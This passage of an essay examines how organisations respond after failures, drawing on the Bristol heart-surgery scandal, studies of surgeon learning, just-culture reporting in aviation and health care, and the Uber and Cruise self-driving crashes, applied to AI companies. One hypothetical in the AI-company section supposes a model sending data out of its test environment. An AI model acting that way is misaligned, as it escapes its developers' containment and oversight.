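Bolsin, who had done the most to measure the problem, resigned and moved to Australia. The hospital also lost much of its expertise in children's pathology, the study of diseased tissue, which helps surgeons understand why a child died.

According to Elliott, Bristol's pathology department had been one of the best before it came under heavy pressure from publicity about the heart unit and about a separate scandal over children's organs kept by a Liverpool hospital. The head of the department retired early and a colleague emigrated. The hospital did not pay to replace them and merged the department with adult services. The two remaining pathologists also left. In 2015 Bristol was still sending samples to London for review.

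Nobody had set out to remove these people. A crisis in one part of an organisation can drive experienced staff out of another, much as Trevor and Nyberg found that resignations followed layoffs. The heart unit's results stayed good, so its death rate did not reflect the loss. The loss may have harmed other patients more, but Elliott gives no figures.

Elliott also asks why the GMC punished only surgeons and a manager. The cardiologists knew the results and could have referred children to other hospitals. A lawyer involved told him that charging more people would have made the case unmanageable. An organisation that dismisses whoever is easiest to build a case against may leave much of the problem in place.

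### How much skill can a person take along?

*The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) tested whether an expert can work equally well anywhere, as Pawade's quick success might suggest. Huckman and Pisano analysed over 38,000 bypass operations, in which the surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery, by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. About 30 per cent of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals in an average quarter, so Huckman and Pisano could compare the same person in two places at roughly the same time, without having to allow for years of extra experience.

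In simplified form, their model was

log-odds of death = a + b × (operations here last quarter) + c × (operations elsewhere last quarter) + controls.

The controls included the patient's condition and the past death rates of the surgeon and the hospital. If practice helped equally wherever a surgeon got it, b and c would be the same, but they differed. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of operations a surgeon did at a hospital was associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death there, or about 19 per cent of the average predicted risk. The same increase in operations elsewhere was associated with a fall of 0.01 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

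Surgeons may do better at their main hospital because they know its staff and equipment, or because a busy surgeon can insist on the best nurses. Huckman and Pisano tried to separate these explanations by adding each surgeon's share of the hospital's operations to their analysis, but this left the difference between b and c too uncertain to tell them apart. Their later article, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), reached the same main conclusion. Its abstract, which Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes, describes the evidence for familiarity as preliminary.

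Their results are consistent with Bristol's experience. Surgeons with a good record across all hospitals went on to have better results, so some skill carries over from one hospital to another, but the benefit of recent practice did not seem to.

In *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, Chen (2021) studied how doctors' experience of working together affected patients. The data were claims for two heart procedures from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Chen measured how much the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient during the hospital stay. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14 per cent, and patients also used fewer medical resources.

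Two hospitals with equally experienced doctors can have different death rates because the doctors at one know each other better. Merging two teams can separate doctors who work well together, even if nobody leaves.

Reorganising can also create familiarity. *Impact of a quality improvement initiative with a dedicated anesthesia team* describes a hospital that assigned a dedicated team of anaesthetists to operations on adults born with heart defects. Deaths within a year fell from 5.8 per cent (38 of 657 patients) to 1.3 per cent (3 of 238). But the study had no comparison hospital, and the rates of stroke and serious kidney injury did not clearly change, so the new team may not explain the whole fall in deaths.

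These effects are much smaller than the gap between Bristol and the other centres. Suppose, for illustration, that a surgeon's death rate is 20 per cent higher in an unfamiliar hospital. Bristol's death rate in the early 1990s was about 2.6 times that of the other centres, so an average surgeon from elsewhere would still have more than halved it. At a hospital with a death rate only 10 per cent above average, the same surgeon would at first raise it. The case for replacing people therefore depends heavily on how bad the existing results are.

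### Who learns from a death?

An organisation that dismisses the person who made a mistake also loses whatever that person learned from it. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) examined how much surgeons learn from their own failures, using data on 71 surgeons in Massachusetts who took up a new form of bypass surgery, performed on a beating heart. The data covered 6,516 operations over ten years, starting soon after the method was introduced, and about 3 per cent of the patients died.

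For each operation, the researchers counted the surgeon's previous successes and deaths with the new method, and those of colleagues at the same hospital. They allowed for the patient's condition and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

| One more past case | Change in the odds that the next patient dies |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower |
| The surgeon's own failure | 19% higher |
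| A colleague's success | No clear change |
| A colleague's failure | 3.5% lower |

Surgeons' results got worse after their own failures and better after their colleagues' failures. KC and colleagues suggest that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult patient, but other people's on poor decisions, which they can then avoid. The data can't confirm this explanation because they don't show what the surgeons thought. The result for colleagues' failures is also fairly weak, significant only at the 10 per cent level.

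This seems to support dismissal, because the surgeon whose patient died seems to learn the wrong lesson while the colleagues who remain learn the right one. KC and colleagues speculate that this could help explain why rocket organisations seemed to learn from failed launches. If those organisations fired the managers responsible, the managers who stayed could have learned from the failure.

But the surgeon's successes count too. A surgeon with the average number of operations in the study, about 92, would have had roughly 3 deaths and 89 successes. Together, the estimates above imply that the odds of death for that surgeon's next patient would be about 13 per cent lower than for the first. Replacing the surgeon with an equally able beginner would therefore slightly raise the odds of death. Bristol avoided this by hiring an experienced surgeon.

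The researchers also found that surgeons with more past successes coped better with a failure. Dismissing an experienced surgeon after one bad outcome may therefore remove one of the people best able to learn from it. Colleagues can learn from it only if they find out what happened, and the dismissed surgeon may be the person who knows most about that.

The study also does not record whether any of the surgeons lost their jobs, so it cannot show the effects of dismissals. Some surgeons may have started taking riskier patients in ways the records did not capture, which would make their own failures look more harmful than they were. Questions about the data in other papers by Gino led several of her co-authors to set up Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in her joint papers came from. Those questions are not evidence against this study, but they make an independent replication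 more valuable.

### When a programme stops

Bristol's children's heart surgery programme also nearly stopped for more than three months in 1995, and the hospital planned to send patients elsewhere. The restart went well, but it is weak evidence about how skills fade during a pause, because the new surgeon had not been through the pause.

Oxford suspended only its switch operations. Its medical director told Aylin and colleagues in 2004 that the unit's mortality had fallen after the suspension. This was the hospital's own account, and stopping a dangerous operation lowers a unit's death rate even if its surgeons do not improve at anything else.

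The pandemic forced hospitals to cut back on surgery without dismissing anyone. *Cardiac Surgery During and After the Pandemic* covers 91,370 heart patients in the UK. The in-hospital death rate rose from 2.32 per cent before the first lockdown to 2.88 per cent during it, and was still 2.52 per cent in the recovery period. Surgeons may have lost some skill, but Covid and delays in treatment could also explain the increase. *Lockdown surgery*, a study of open-heart operations in the second half of 2020, found no difference in mortality compared with an earlier period. Both studies concern a slowdown more than a full stop, and neither gives much reason to think a short slowdown does lasting harm.

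Splitting up a team may have longer-lasting effects. *Holding pediatric cardiac surgery together*, a surgeon's account of 25 years in Serbia, reports that the number of operations fell after the hospital divided its department in 1998 and only began to rise again around 2004. That period included the war of 1999, so the division was probably not the only cause. The number of operations also doesn't measure how safe the unit was.

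*Early and Late Outcomes after Arterial Switch Operation* describes how a hospital in Vilnius, Lithuania, brought in a specialist from Southampton after years of unsatisfactory results. The specialist led a programme to teach the local team between 1999 and 2002, so the hospital gained outside skill without losing the people who already worked there. It performed 24 switch operations in those four years, compared with 17 in the previous 22. The paper attributes the high overall mortality, 23.6 per cent, mainly to the early years.

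There is little evidence on the effects of stopping programmes. Bristol and Oxford suspended operations because of poor results, but their death rates cover only the patients they treated. Those rates do not show how patients fared elsewhere, how long they waited or how many staff left for good. A hospital could improve its own figures by closing a programme while its former patients did worse, and a study of that hospital alone would miss the harm.

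### From heart surgery to AI

The findings on familiarity probably apply to AI companies, where the problem may be even greater. Heart surgeons use much the same instruments everywhere, but AI companies build many of their own tools for training, testing and monitoring. An engineer hired from a rival may know the field well but still need months to learn which internal alerts to trust.

The findings on practice apply less well to AI companies. Surgeons repeat similar operations dozens of times a year and soon learn how each one turned out. Some work at an AI company is like this, such as test driving or sorting through incident reports. But decisions about whether to release a powerful new model come up only a few times a year, and each model is different, so neither the person who was dismissed nor a newcomer gets much practice at them.

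Outcomes are also easier to measure in surgery. A death within 30 days is hard to dispute, and Bristol had ten other centres to compare itself with. A self-driving company can count crashes per mile, but developers of general-purpose models have no agreed measure of harm. Even at Bristol, it took years to distinguish the deaths from chance. Aylin and colleagues concluded that analysing one year of data at a time would probably have missed the problem. An AI company's board that dismisses people within weeks of a failure will usually have much weaker evidence about who or what was at fault.

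Medicine also has licences that doctors keep when they change employers. Bristol could hire a surgeon with recognised training and a record that other surgeons could judge, and the GMC could stop a doctor from repeating mistakes at another hospital. AI engineers and executives need no licence, so a company that dismisses one may move the bad practice to a competitor. The GMC could also restrict part of a doctor's work, as when it barred Dhasmana from operating on children but let him remain a doctor. No outside body can take away an AI executive's authority over releases and leave the rest of the job intact.

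## Do dismissals make the remaining staff report less?

Dismissals can also change what an organisation learns from the people who stay. Often only the person who made an error, or narrowly avoided one, knows that it happened. When a company dismisses somebody after a failure, that person's colleagues see that they might lose their own jobs if they speak up. Engineers who stay but keep quiet still have knowledge that the company would lose if they left. Managers could recover it in one conversation, but they don't know there is anything to ask about.

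The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, describes an anaesthetist who had two drugs side by side in a drawer, both with yellow labels and yellow caps. One paralysed the patient and the other reversed the paralysis. At the end of an operation, he mistakenly gave a second dose of the paralysing drug. The patient came to no harm. When he told his colleagues, he found that they had made the same mistake and knew the danger, yet none of them had spoken out.

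To see why people might stay quiet, suppose that they care only about keeping their jobs. It then makes sense to report a near miss only if

r < d × c,

where r is the chance that reporting it leads to dismissal, d is the chance that it comes to light anyway, and c is the chance of dismissal if it does. If one hidden near miss in 50 comes to light and the company always dismisses whoever hid it, d × c is 2 per cent. Anyone who thinks reporting carries a greater risk than that will keep quiet. The company can't raise c any further, and d is low because near misses leave few traces, so its best option is to lower r. Most people also feel some duty to report, so they will accept more risk than this, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

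Fear is only one influence on reporting. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of Denmark's aviation authority, also lists whether people recognise that something was unsafe, know the reporting system, find it easy to use and see value in it. A company that reorganises its teams may therefore receive fewer reports simply because staff no longer know where to send them.

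Few studies directly test how dismissals affect reporting. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of health workers involved in such incidents. Most measured the workers' distress and recovery, and none followed them over time to see whether they reported more or fewer incidents. The evidence that dismissals discourage reporting comes instead from studies of punitive managers, prosecutions and changes in the law.

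### Why better teams can record more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, set out to test whether well-led hospital teams made fewer drug errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, an account of her 1996 paper, investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential reports from staff. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about their managers and teams.

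Units that rated their nurse managers more highly had more detected errors. The correlation between detected errors and the manager's coaching was 0.74. Another researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, this ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

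Edmondson concluded that the good teams were probably more willing to report their errors. To check, she separated the errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports from those they also found in the charts. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for the first group and 0.31 for the second, as one would expect if managers mainly affected reporting. But with only eight units, both correlations are very imprecise and might not really differ. Only 55 per cent of the staff answered the survey, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from those investigators detected.

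The study did not involve dismissals, but it shows why a board cannot judge a restructuring by counting error reports. Suppose a team makes 40 errors a month and reports half of them, so its managers see 20. After dismissals, the team makes 50 errors a month and reports a fifth of them. The managers now see 10 and conclude that errors have halved, when they have risen by a quarter. The company needs a way to measure errors that does not depend on staff reporting them, such as automatic logs or regular checks of a random sample of cases.

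### What changed reporting in air traffic control

In the late 1990s, Danish air traffic controllers rarely reported losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the required minimum distance. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) attributes this to fear of punishment, especially when the controller was partly to blame. Lack of confidentiality also discouraged reporting. In 1997 the aviation authority had to disclose the contents of reports under freedom of information law, and according to Christensen it received half as many in 1998 as in 1996.

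Parliament changed the law in 2001 to require pilots, controllers and other licensed staff to report incidents or face a fine. In return, the authorities could not punish them based on what they reported, and revealing a reporter's identity became an offence. The protection applied to reports made within 72 hours and did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or the use of drugs or alcohol.

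In the first year, reports from controllers rose from 15 to 980, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation specialists. This figure, which advocates usually quote, exaggerates the change in people's willingness to report, because the law also required controllers to report much smaller matters, such as equipment faults and departures from procedure. Reports of losses of separation, a fairer comparison, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Reports from flight crews rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

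A threefold increase is still large, but Denmark introduced the duty to report, confidentiality and protection from punishment together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. There was no comparison country, and more reports do not prove that flying became safer. For example, Christensen describes a 2002 campaign against runway incursions, where an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission. Reported incursions by private pilots rose from 23 that year to 52 the next, then fell to 9 by 2006. The campaign may have taught pilots first to recognise incursions and then to avoid them, but the fall could also have happened because pilots lost interest in reporting.

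A Dutch case is closer to a dismissal because the authorities singled out individuals. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon, a journalist at Flight International, reports that Dutch controllers then filed half as many incident reports. The head of the Dutch air traffic control service said it was still suffering the effects.

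In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit recording from a 1995 crash and charged the pilots with manslaughter. According to Dekker, other pilots then began switching off the recorders on their own flights. The harm went beyond missing reports, because investigators would need those recordings after the next crash.

These cases make it plausible that dismissals reduce reporting, though a criminal charge is more frightening than losing a job. The Dutch figure also comes from organisations that were campaigning to protect controllers from prosecution, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Even in normal times, controllers may leave many incidents unreported. Paul Wilson, an official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, told FlightGlobal that he believed more than ten incidents probably went unreported for each one reported.

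The Danish system was meant to collect warnings before accidents, and its protections do not cover accidents themselves. Yet serious accidents are the usual reason boards restructure. A company that adopted similar rules would still have to decide how to treat people after a disaster, and its decision would affect whether other staff believed its promise to protect those who report near misses.

### Mersey Care's experiment

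At Mersey Care, a mental health and community trust in north-west England with about 8,000 staff, many incidents had led to suspension, and half of the clinical staff said they felt inhibited from speaking out. In 2016 the trust began taking a restorative approach to discipline. Managers were to start by asking who had been hurt, what those people needed and who was responsible for providing it, rather than who was at fault. The trust also stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence that they posed a threat.

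In *Restorative Just Culture*, Kaur, de Boer and colleagues evaluated the results. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two divisions of the trust fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017, which the researchers took as a sign of greater trust.

The evaluation is weak evidence for that conclusion. The fall in suspensions partly reflects the freeze itself. The rise in reports covers years before the new approach began, and the researchers assumed the true number of incidents had stayed about the same. They had no comparison trust and interviewed mainly managers. They estimated savings of about £2.5 million by assuming that the new approach had caused half of the total fall in costs.

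Two of the co-authors worked for Mersey Care, and a third was Dekker, a leading advocate of the approach. NHS England (2021) describes the trust as working with him on a study "highlighting the economic case", which suggests that they expected a favourable answer. Northumbria University reports more impressive later figures, including a 95 per cent fall in suspensions, but it runs courses on the method with the trust.

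Other hospitals have reported similar results. McKay, Innes and Hope (2025) reviewed 23 studies of such programmes and found links between them and increased incident reporting. These results show that organisations can become more lenient and receive more reports, but they don't show what happens to reporting when an organisation starts dismissing people.

### The case for punishment

People who defend dismissals argue that some fear is useful. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed after a fire in its hold, killing 110 people. Mechanics had failed to put safety caps on oxygen generators on board. Dekker cites an aviation magazine editor who supported criminal charges, arguing that people should have some fear of the consequences of doing their jobs badly. GAIN Working Group E quotes a similar argument from the American Law Institute, whose model criminal code is influential in the United States.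 The institute argues that the prospect of punishment gives people another reason to think before they act.

The usual reply is that the threat of dismissal cannot deter people from a mistake they do not know they are making. Dekker adds that threats discourage reporting rather than error, and that anxiety distracts people from their work. This reply is convincing when somebody misreads a label, but much less so when an executive has a week to decide whether to skip a safety test, knows the danger and expects a bonus for finishing early. The executive has time to consider the risk of dismissal before deciding.

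Victims are also owed an account of what happened, and some will want the person responsible to lose their job. Dekker accepts that protecting reports can keep information from patients and families who are entitled to it. *Humanizing harm*, an article on restorative practice in health care, proposes bringing the people harmed together with those responsible. It describes tentative evidence that most people find it validating to tell their story this way. That might satisfy a family who want an apology and an explanation, but it does not settle whether the person responsible should keep the power to do the same thing again.

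Regulators also have a stake in dismissals, because they rely on a company's information to decide whether its system may operate. A regulator that has caught an executive hiding facts has good reason to distrust that executive's next submission, even if everything in it is true.

Keeping a manager who concealed problems can also silence staff. If employees know that the manager suppressed the last warning, they have little reason to risk sending another. Edmondson's study gives this some support. She said in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) that openness varied between units of the same hospital and had much to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. If so, replacing one authoritarian manager might increase reporting more than any new policy. Her study did not test this, because it compared units at one time rather than following them through a change of manager.

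How a dismissal affects reporting therefore depends on why colleagues think it happened. In the simple model above, dismissing someone who admitted an honest mistake raises r and makes silence more attractive, while dismissing someone for hiding a mistake raises c and makes silence less attractive. After a mass layoff, people may not know why particular colleagues were dismissed, and those who had reported problems may assume that reporting was the reason.

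### Where to draw the line, and who draws it

Just culture is a rule for responding to error that protects honest mistakes and reports but not recklessness or concealment. It is meant to combine the benefits of leniency and punishment. The psychologist James Reason, who helped develop the idea, criticised the "no-blame" policies of the 1990s because they failed to deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly took dangerous risks. He wrote in the foreword to GAIN Working Group E's guide that aviation organisations judged that only about 10 per cent of the actions contributing to bad events were culpable.

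Many versions of just culture sort conduct into three categories.

| Conduct | What distinguishes it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The person did something they did not intend, or misjudged the situation | Support the person and fix whatever made the mistake easy |
| Risky habit | The person skipped a safeguard, often because doing so had come to seem normal | Coach the person and change the pressures that encouraged the habit |
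| Recklessness | The person knowingly disregarded a serious and unjustifiable risk | Discipline, which may include dismissal |

Reason proposed a substitution test for this decision, in which investigators ask whether another person with similar skills and experience might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, the individual is probably not to blame. But when a whole team has drifted into bad practice, as Vaughan found at NASA, everybody passes the test. It may be right to excuse them all, but somebody still has to change the practice.

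People often disagree about which category applies. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short films of unsafe care to 449 health workers, managers and members of the public in Spain. The participants chose the same category as the researchers 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Agreement with the researchers was higher for recklessness, at 67 per cent. Representatives of the public chose "reckless" more often than managers (30 per cent compared with 23 per cent).

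The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, so agreement would probably be higher in everyday ones. But nobody died in any of the films, and *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* notes that the severity of an outcome distorts people's judgement of what led to it. A board that meets days after a death will find it hard to judge an earlier decision as it looked at the time.

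Dekker's deeper objection is that "reckless" is a judgement people make about an act, not a fact investigators can discover, so what matters most is who has the power to make that judgement. Directors who cut the testing budget have an interest in calling an engineer reckless, and a regulator that failed to inspect the company may share it. Dekker suggests involving people who do the same job in the judgement, and having a safety department respond first instead of the person's own manager.

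Denmark's air traffic control company does something like this. Its investigators generally continue to work as controllers, and only they know who filed a report. They may give managers the name in cases of gross negligence or substance abuse, or if the person seems no longer competent. Managers can then retrain the controller or take them off the job, but only for safety, not as punishment. The investigators still have to decide when to disclose a name, but they understand the work and are not responsible for the budget.

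### Three cases at an AI company

Suppose an engineer sees an alert that a model is sending data out of its test environment, mistakes it for a routine network fault and closes it. To apply the substitution test, the company could show the same alert to ten engineers of similar experience, mixed in with ordinary ones and without revealing what happened. If four of them also close it, the main problem is the alert, and the engineer should stay and can help redesign it. If all ten recognise the danger, the engineer may need training or different work, but has still made an honest error. Dismissal would give the next person who closes an alert by mistake a reason not to report it.

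In another case, a manager removes a second reviewer's check on software updates to save two days. If other teams had been skipping the check for months and senior managers had praised their speed, this is a risky habit, and the company should restore the check and change the deadlines. If an engineer had warned the manager in writing that the check had caught a dangerous fault the week before, removing it looks reckless, and dismissal may be justified even if no harm followed. The senior managers who set the deadlines should not decide whether the manager was reckless.

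Suppose an executive learns that a system injured someone and leaves this out of a report to the regulator, much as California officials accused Cruise of withholding a video. If the executive knew that the regulator needed the information, they are not protected under just culture, even if the injury resulted from an honest error. Removing the executive may encourage reporting, particularly if staff would otherwise have had to send future warnings through them. The board should first find out whether its own members or lawyers approved the omission, and should protect any junior employees who come forward about it. It should also get a full account from the executive before they leave, because nobody else may know what else the company has kept from the regulator.

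## What happened when Uber and Cruise restructured after their crashes?

In 2018, an Uber test operator was streaming a television show when her car killed a pedestrian. Uber laid off most of its operators and kept the managers who had set their working conditions. Cruise's owners faced a different problem in 2023, similar to having an executive who leaves an injury out of a report, and Cruise started its cuts with executives and commercial staff. Both companies returned to the road cautiously, and both programmes ended within three years of their crashes.

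### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's self-driving system was travelling at about 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car did next.

Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before settling on a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

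The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. The engineers had designed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because they worried about false alarms and expected the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the crash, so the car only started to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

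The operator had been looking down for 5 of the last 6 seconds before the crash. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking towards the place where she had put her phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

### Operators or managers?

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and traced them all to an inadequate safety culture. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the actions of the car and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). Arizona prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

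Uber had made the safety driver's job harder in the autumn of 2017, five months before the crash. Until then, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. To put more cars on the road, Uber gave both tasks to one person and replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet. Cruise still used two people in each test car, according to Fortune (2019).

Removing a second operator can greatly increase the share of hazards that are missed. Suppose that each of two operators misses 2 per cent of hazards, independently of the other. Together they miss 0.04 per cent, so removing one multiplies the missed hazards by 50. The true effect would be smaller because real colleagues are not independent, since they may chat or both look at the same thing. But a second operator would also have made it harder for the first to watch television.

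Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during self-driving tests, because its radar and the self-driving system's might interfere with each other. Later tests suggested that the Volvo system could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had a practical reason for each of these decisions, but together they left one person as the last protection against software that Uber knew was unfinished.

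People are bad at monitoring automated systems, and the NTSB cites research showing that the more reliable a system is, the less likely its human monitor is to notice when it fails. The operator had driven the same loop 73 times, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, and Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. In the models of learning described earlier, each trip adds to an organisation's useful experience, but operators here may also have learned from each uneventful trip that they didn't need to watch.

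Between April 2017 and February 2018, before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Operators could be dismissed for using a phone, but they were unlikely to be caught because Uber seldom checked the video from inside its cars unless somebody had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of the operator in the crash before it happened, and she had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

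The operators told CityLab (2018) that they had complained for months about long, tedious and solitary shifts that encouraged complacency and exhaustion. Uber's self-driving unit had a team for the technical safety of the cars but no separate department for the safety of its road tests. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

On this evidence, the management system was more at fault than the operators as a group. The operator broke a clear rule throughout the trip, and even a just culture might not protect her. But 18 colleagues were found to have broken the same rule even though checks were weak, which suggests that replacing her with another operator would have left much of the risk in place.

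### Uber lays off the people at the wheel

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later, and Uber chose not to renew its California permit. In May it announced it was closing the Tempe operation. Pullen (2018), in *Uber's Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*, reports that 300 test drivers lost their jobs. The NTSB counted 254 operators and 16 supervisors, plus administrative staff, so Pullen's figure may cover the whole site.

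The operators in Pittsburgh and San Francisco stayed at home on full pay and expected to return. One told CityLab that they had expected Uber to retrain them. On 11 July, Uber told the operators that their jobs no longer existed. Automotive Fleet's *Uber Terminates 100 Self-Driving Car Operators* (2018) reports that Uber dismissed about 100 operators in Pittsburgh and planned about 55 new "mission specialist" jobs, which would involve working on test tracks as well as roads and giving engineers more technical feedback. The dismissed operators had first priority in applying for these jobs, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Lays Off Self-Driving Car Safety Drivers in Pittsburgh*.

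Uber had employed about 400 operators at its peak, and would have lost 86 per cent of them even if former operators had filled all 55 new posts. That would be a heavy loss of personnel under Anderlohr's method for estimating the cost of a break in production. But some of what the operators had learned, such as the habit of trusting the car, was worth losing. Some of their other knowledge was no longer useful, because Uber had left Tempe and was rewriting parts of the software. Their sense of when a self-driving car was about to make a mistake would still have helped.

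The new posts also gave operators a better way to pass on what they knew. A company may learn more from 55 operators who speak directly to engineers than from 400 whose managers ignore them. But this gain came from redesigning the job, and Uber could have given the redesigned job to more of its existing operators.

A current employee told CityLab that he doubted that Uber had removed the right people. The unit's leaders were all still there, as were the engineers who might have been responsible for the faulty software. He expected those leaders to cause the same problems again.

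### What was different when Uber restarted

Uber resumed self-driving tests on public roads on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash. By then it had carried out an internal review and paid for an external one. The external reviewers' advice included basics such as giving every position a complete, up-to-date job description. The table shows the main changes the NTSB recorded.

| | At the crash | At the restart |
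|---|---|---|
| People in each car | One operator | Two mission specialists |
| Maximum speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Where the cars drove themselves on public roads | Routes in several cities | A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Software's response to an emergency | A one-second delay, and no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | Immediate braking, even if it could only soften the impact |
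| Pedestrians outside crosswalks | The software did not expect them to cross | The software allowed for it |
| Checks on the driver's attention | Occasional reviews of video | A camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor |
| Responsibility for operational safety | The head of operations | A separate safety department |

Uber hired an experienced safety manager to run the new department and someone from aviation to run its operational safety team. It made that team and the training team independent of the people who developed and tested the cars. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop, which is weaker than having the power to stop it. That difference can matter a great deal, as NASA's history shows.

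The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit, but said they only began to address the problems. Uber was also building a safety management system, a formal method of finding risks and checking that precautions work. In May 2019 the system was at an early stage, and Uber expected to need four or five years to finish it.

Very little of this required Uber to dismiss anyone. It could have turned on the Volvo's automatic braking and put a second person in each car while keeping all its operators. The head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, was still in charge when Uber agreed to sell it. The employee's prediction therefore looks too pessimistic about procedures. Leaders can change how they work when they have reasons as strong as a death, a federal investigation and a closed testing site.

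### Was the restarted programme safer?

Uber reran the Tempe crash in a simulation with its newer software. The simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is good evidence that the engineers had fixed this fault. However, Uber ran the simulation itself, and a known crash is easier to prevent than an unforeseen one.

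Uber had originally delayed the brakes to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more of this braking after the restart. However, the cars were now driving at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in self-driving mode. Other vehicles hit the test car in 33 of them, and vandals damaged parked or stopped cars in two. A fair comparison with the restart would require similar roads and the number of miles driven in each period. A car at 25 mph has 31 per cent of the energy it has at 45 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed. The lower speed on the Pittsburgh loop should therefore have made crashes milder even if Uber had changed nothing else.

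Deaths are too rare to help. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about

3 / n deaths per mile.

American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so Uber would have had to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that its cars had a lower death rate. Ten cars circling at 25 mph for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 500 years to cover that distance. Such a cautious restart protects the public well, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the restructuring worked.

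### Uber sells the unit

In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a rival developer of self-driving vehicles, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The sale closed in January 2021. Uber was cutting costs during the pandemic and the unit was expensive, so the sale is not evidence that the post-crash changes had failed.

In an interview published by Aurora (2021), Sumwalt discussed the NTSB's decision to close its recommendation that the unit finish its safety management system. The NTSB had rated the unit's response "Exceeds Recommended Action", its top rating, which only five other highway recommendations had received since 2010. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the closing date as April 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the 2021 interview.

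The rating is the best outside evidence that Uber's changes were serious, but it measures how well the company carried out a recommendation rather than how often its cars crashed. The people who built the system had stayed long enough to make progress on it. Their unit had lost most of its operators but kept its leaders and many of its engineers.

### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The car braked but struck her. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and followed its usual procedure of pulling over, which dragged her 20 feet.

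Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with officials after the crash. In its report to the boards of Cruise and GM, published in January 2024, the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that senior leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision. They told officials and journalists about the other driver but left out the dragging.

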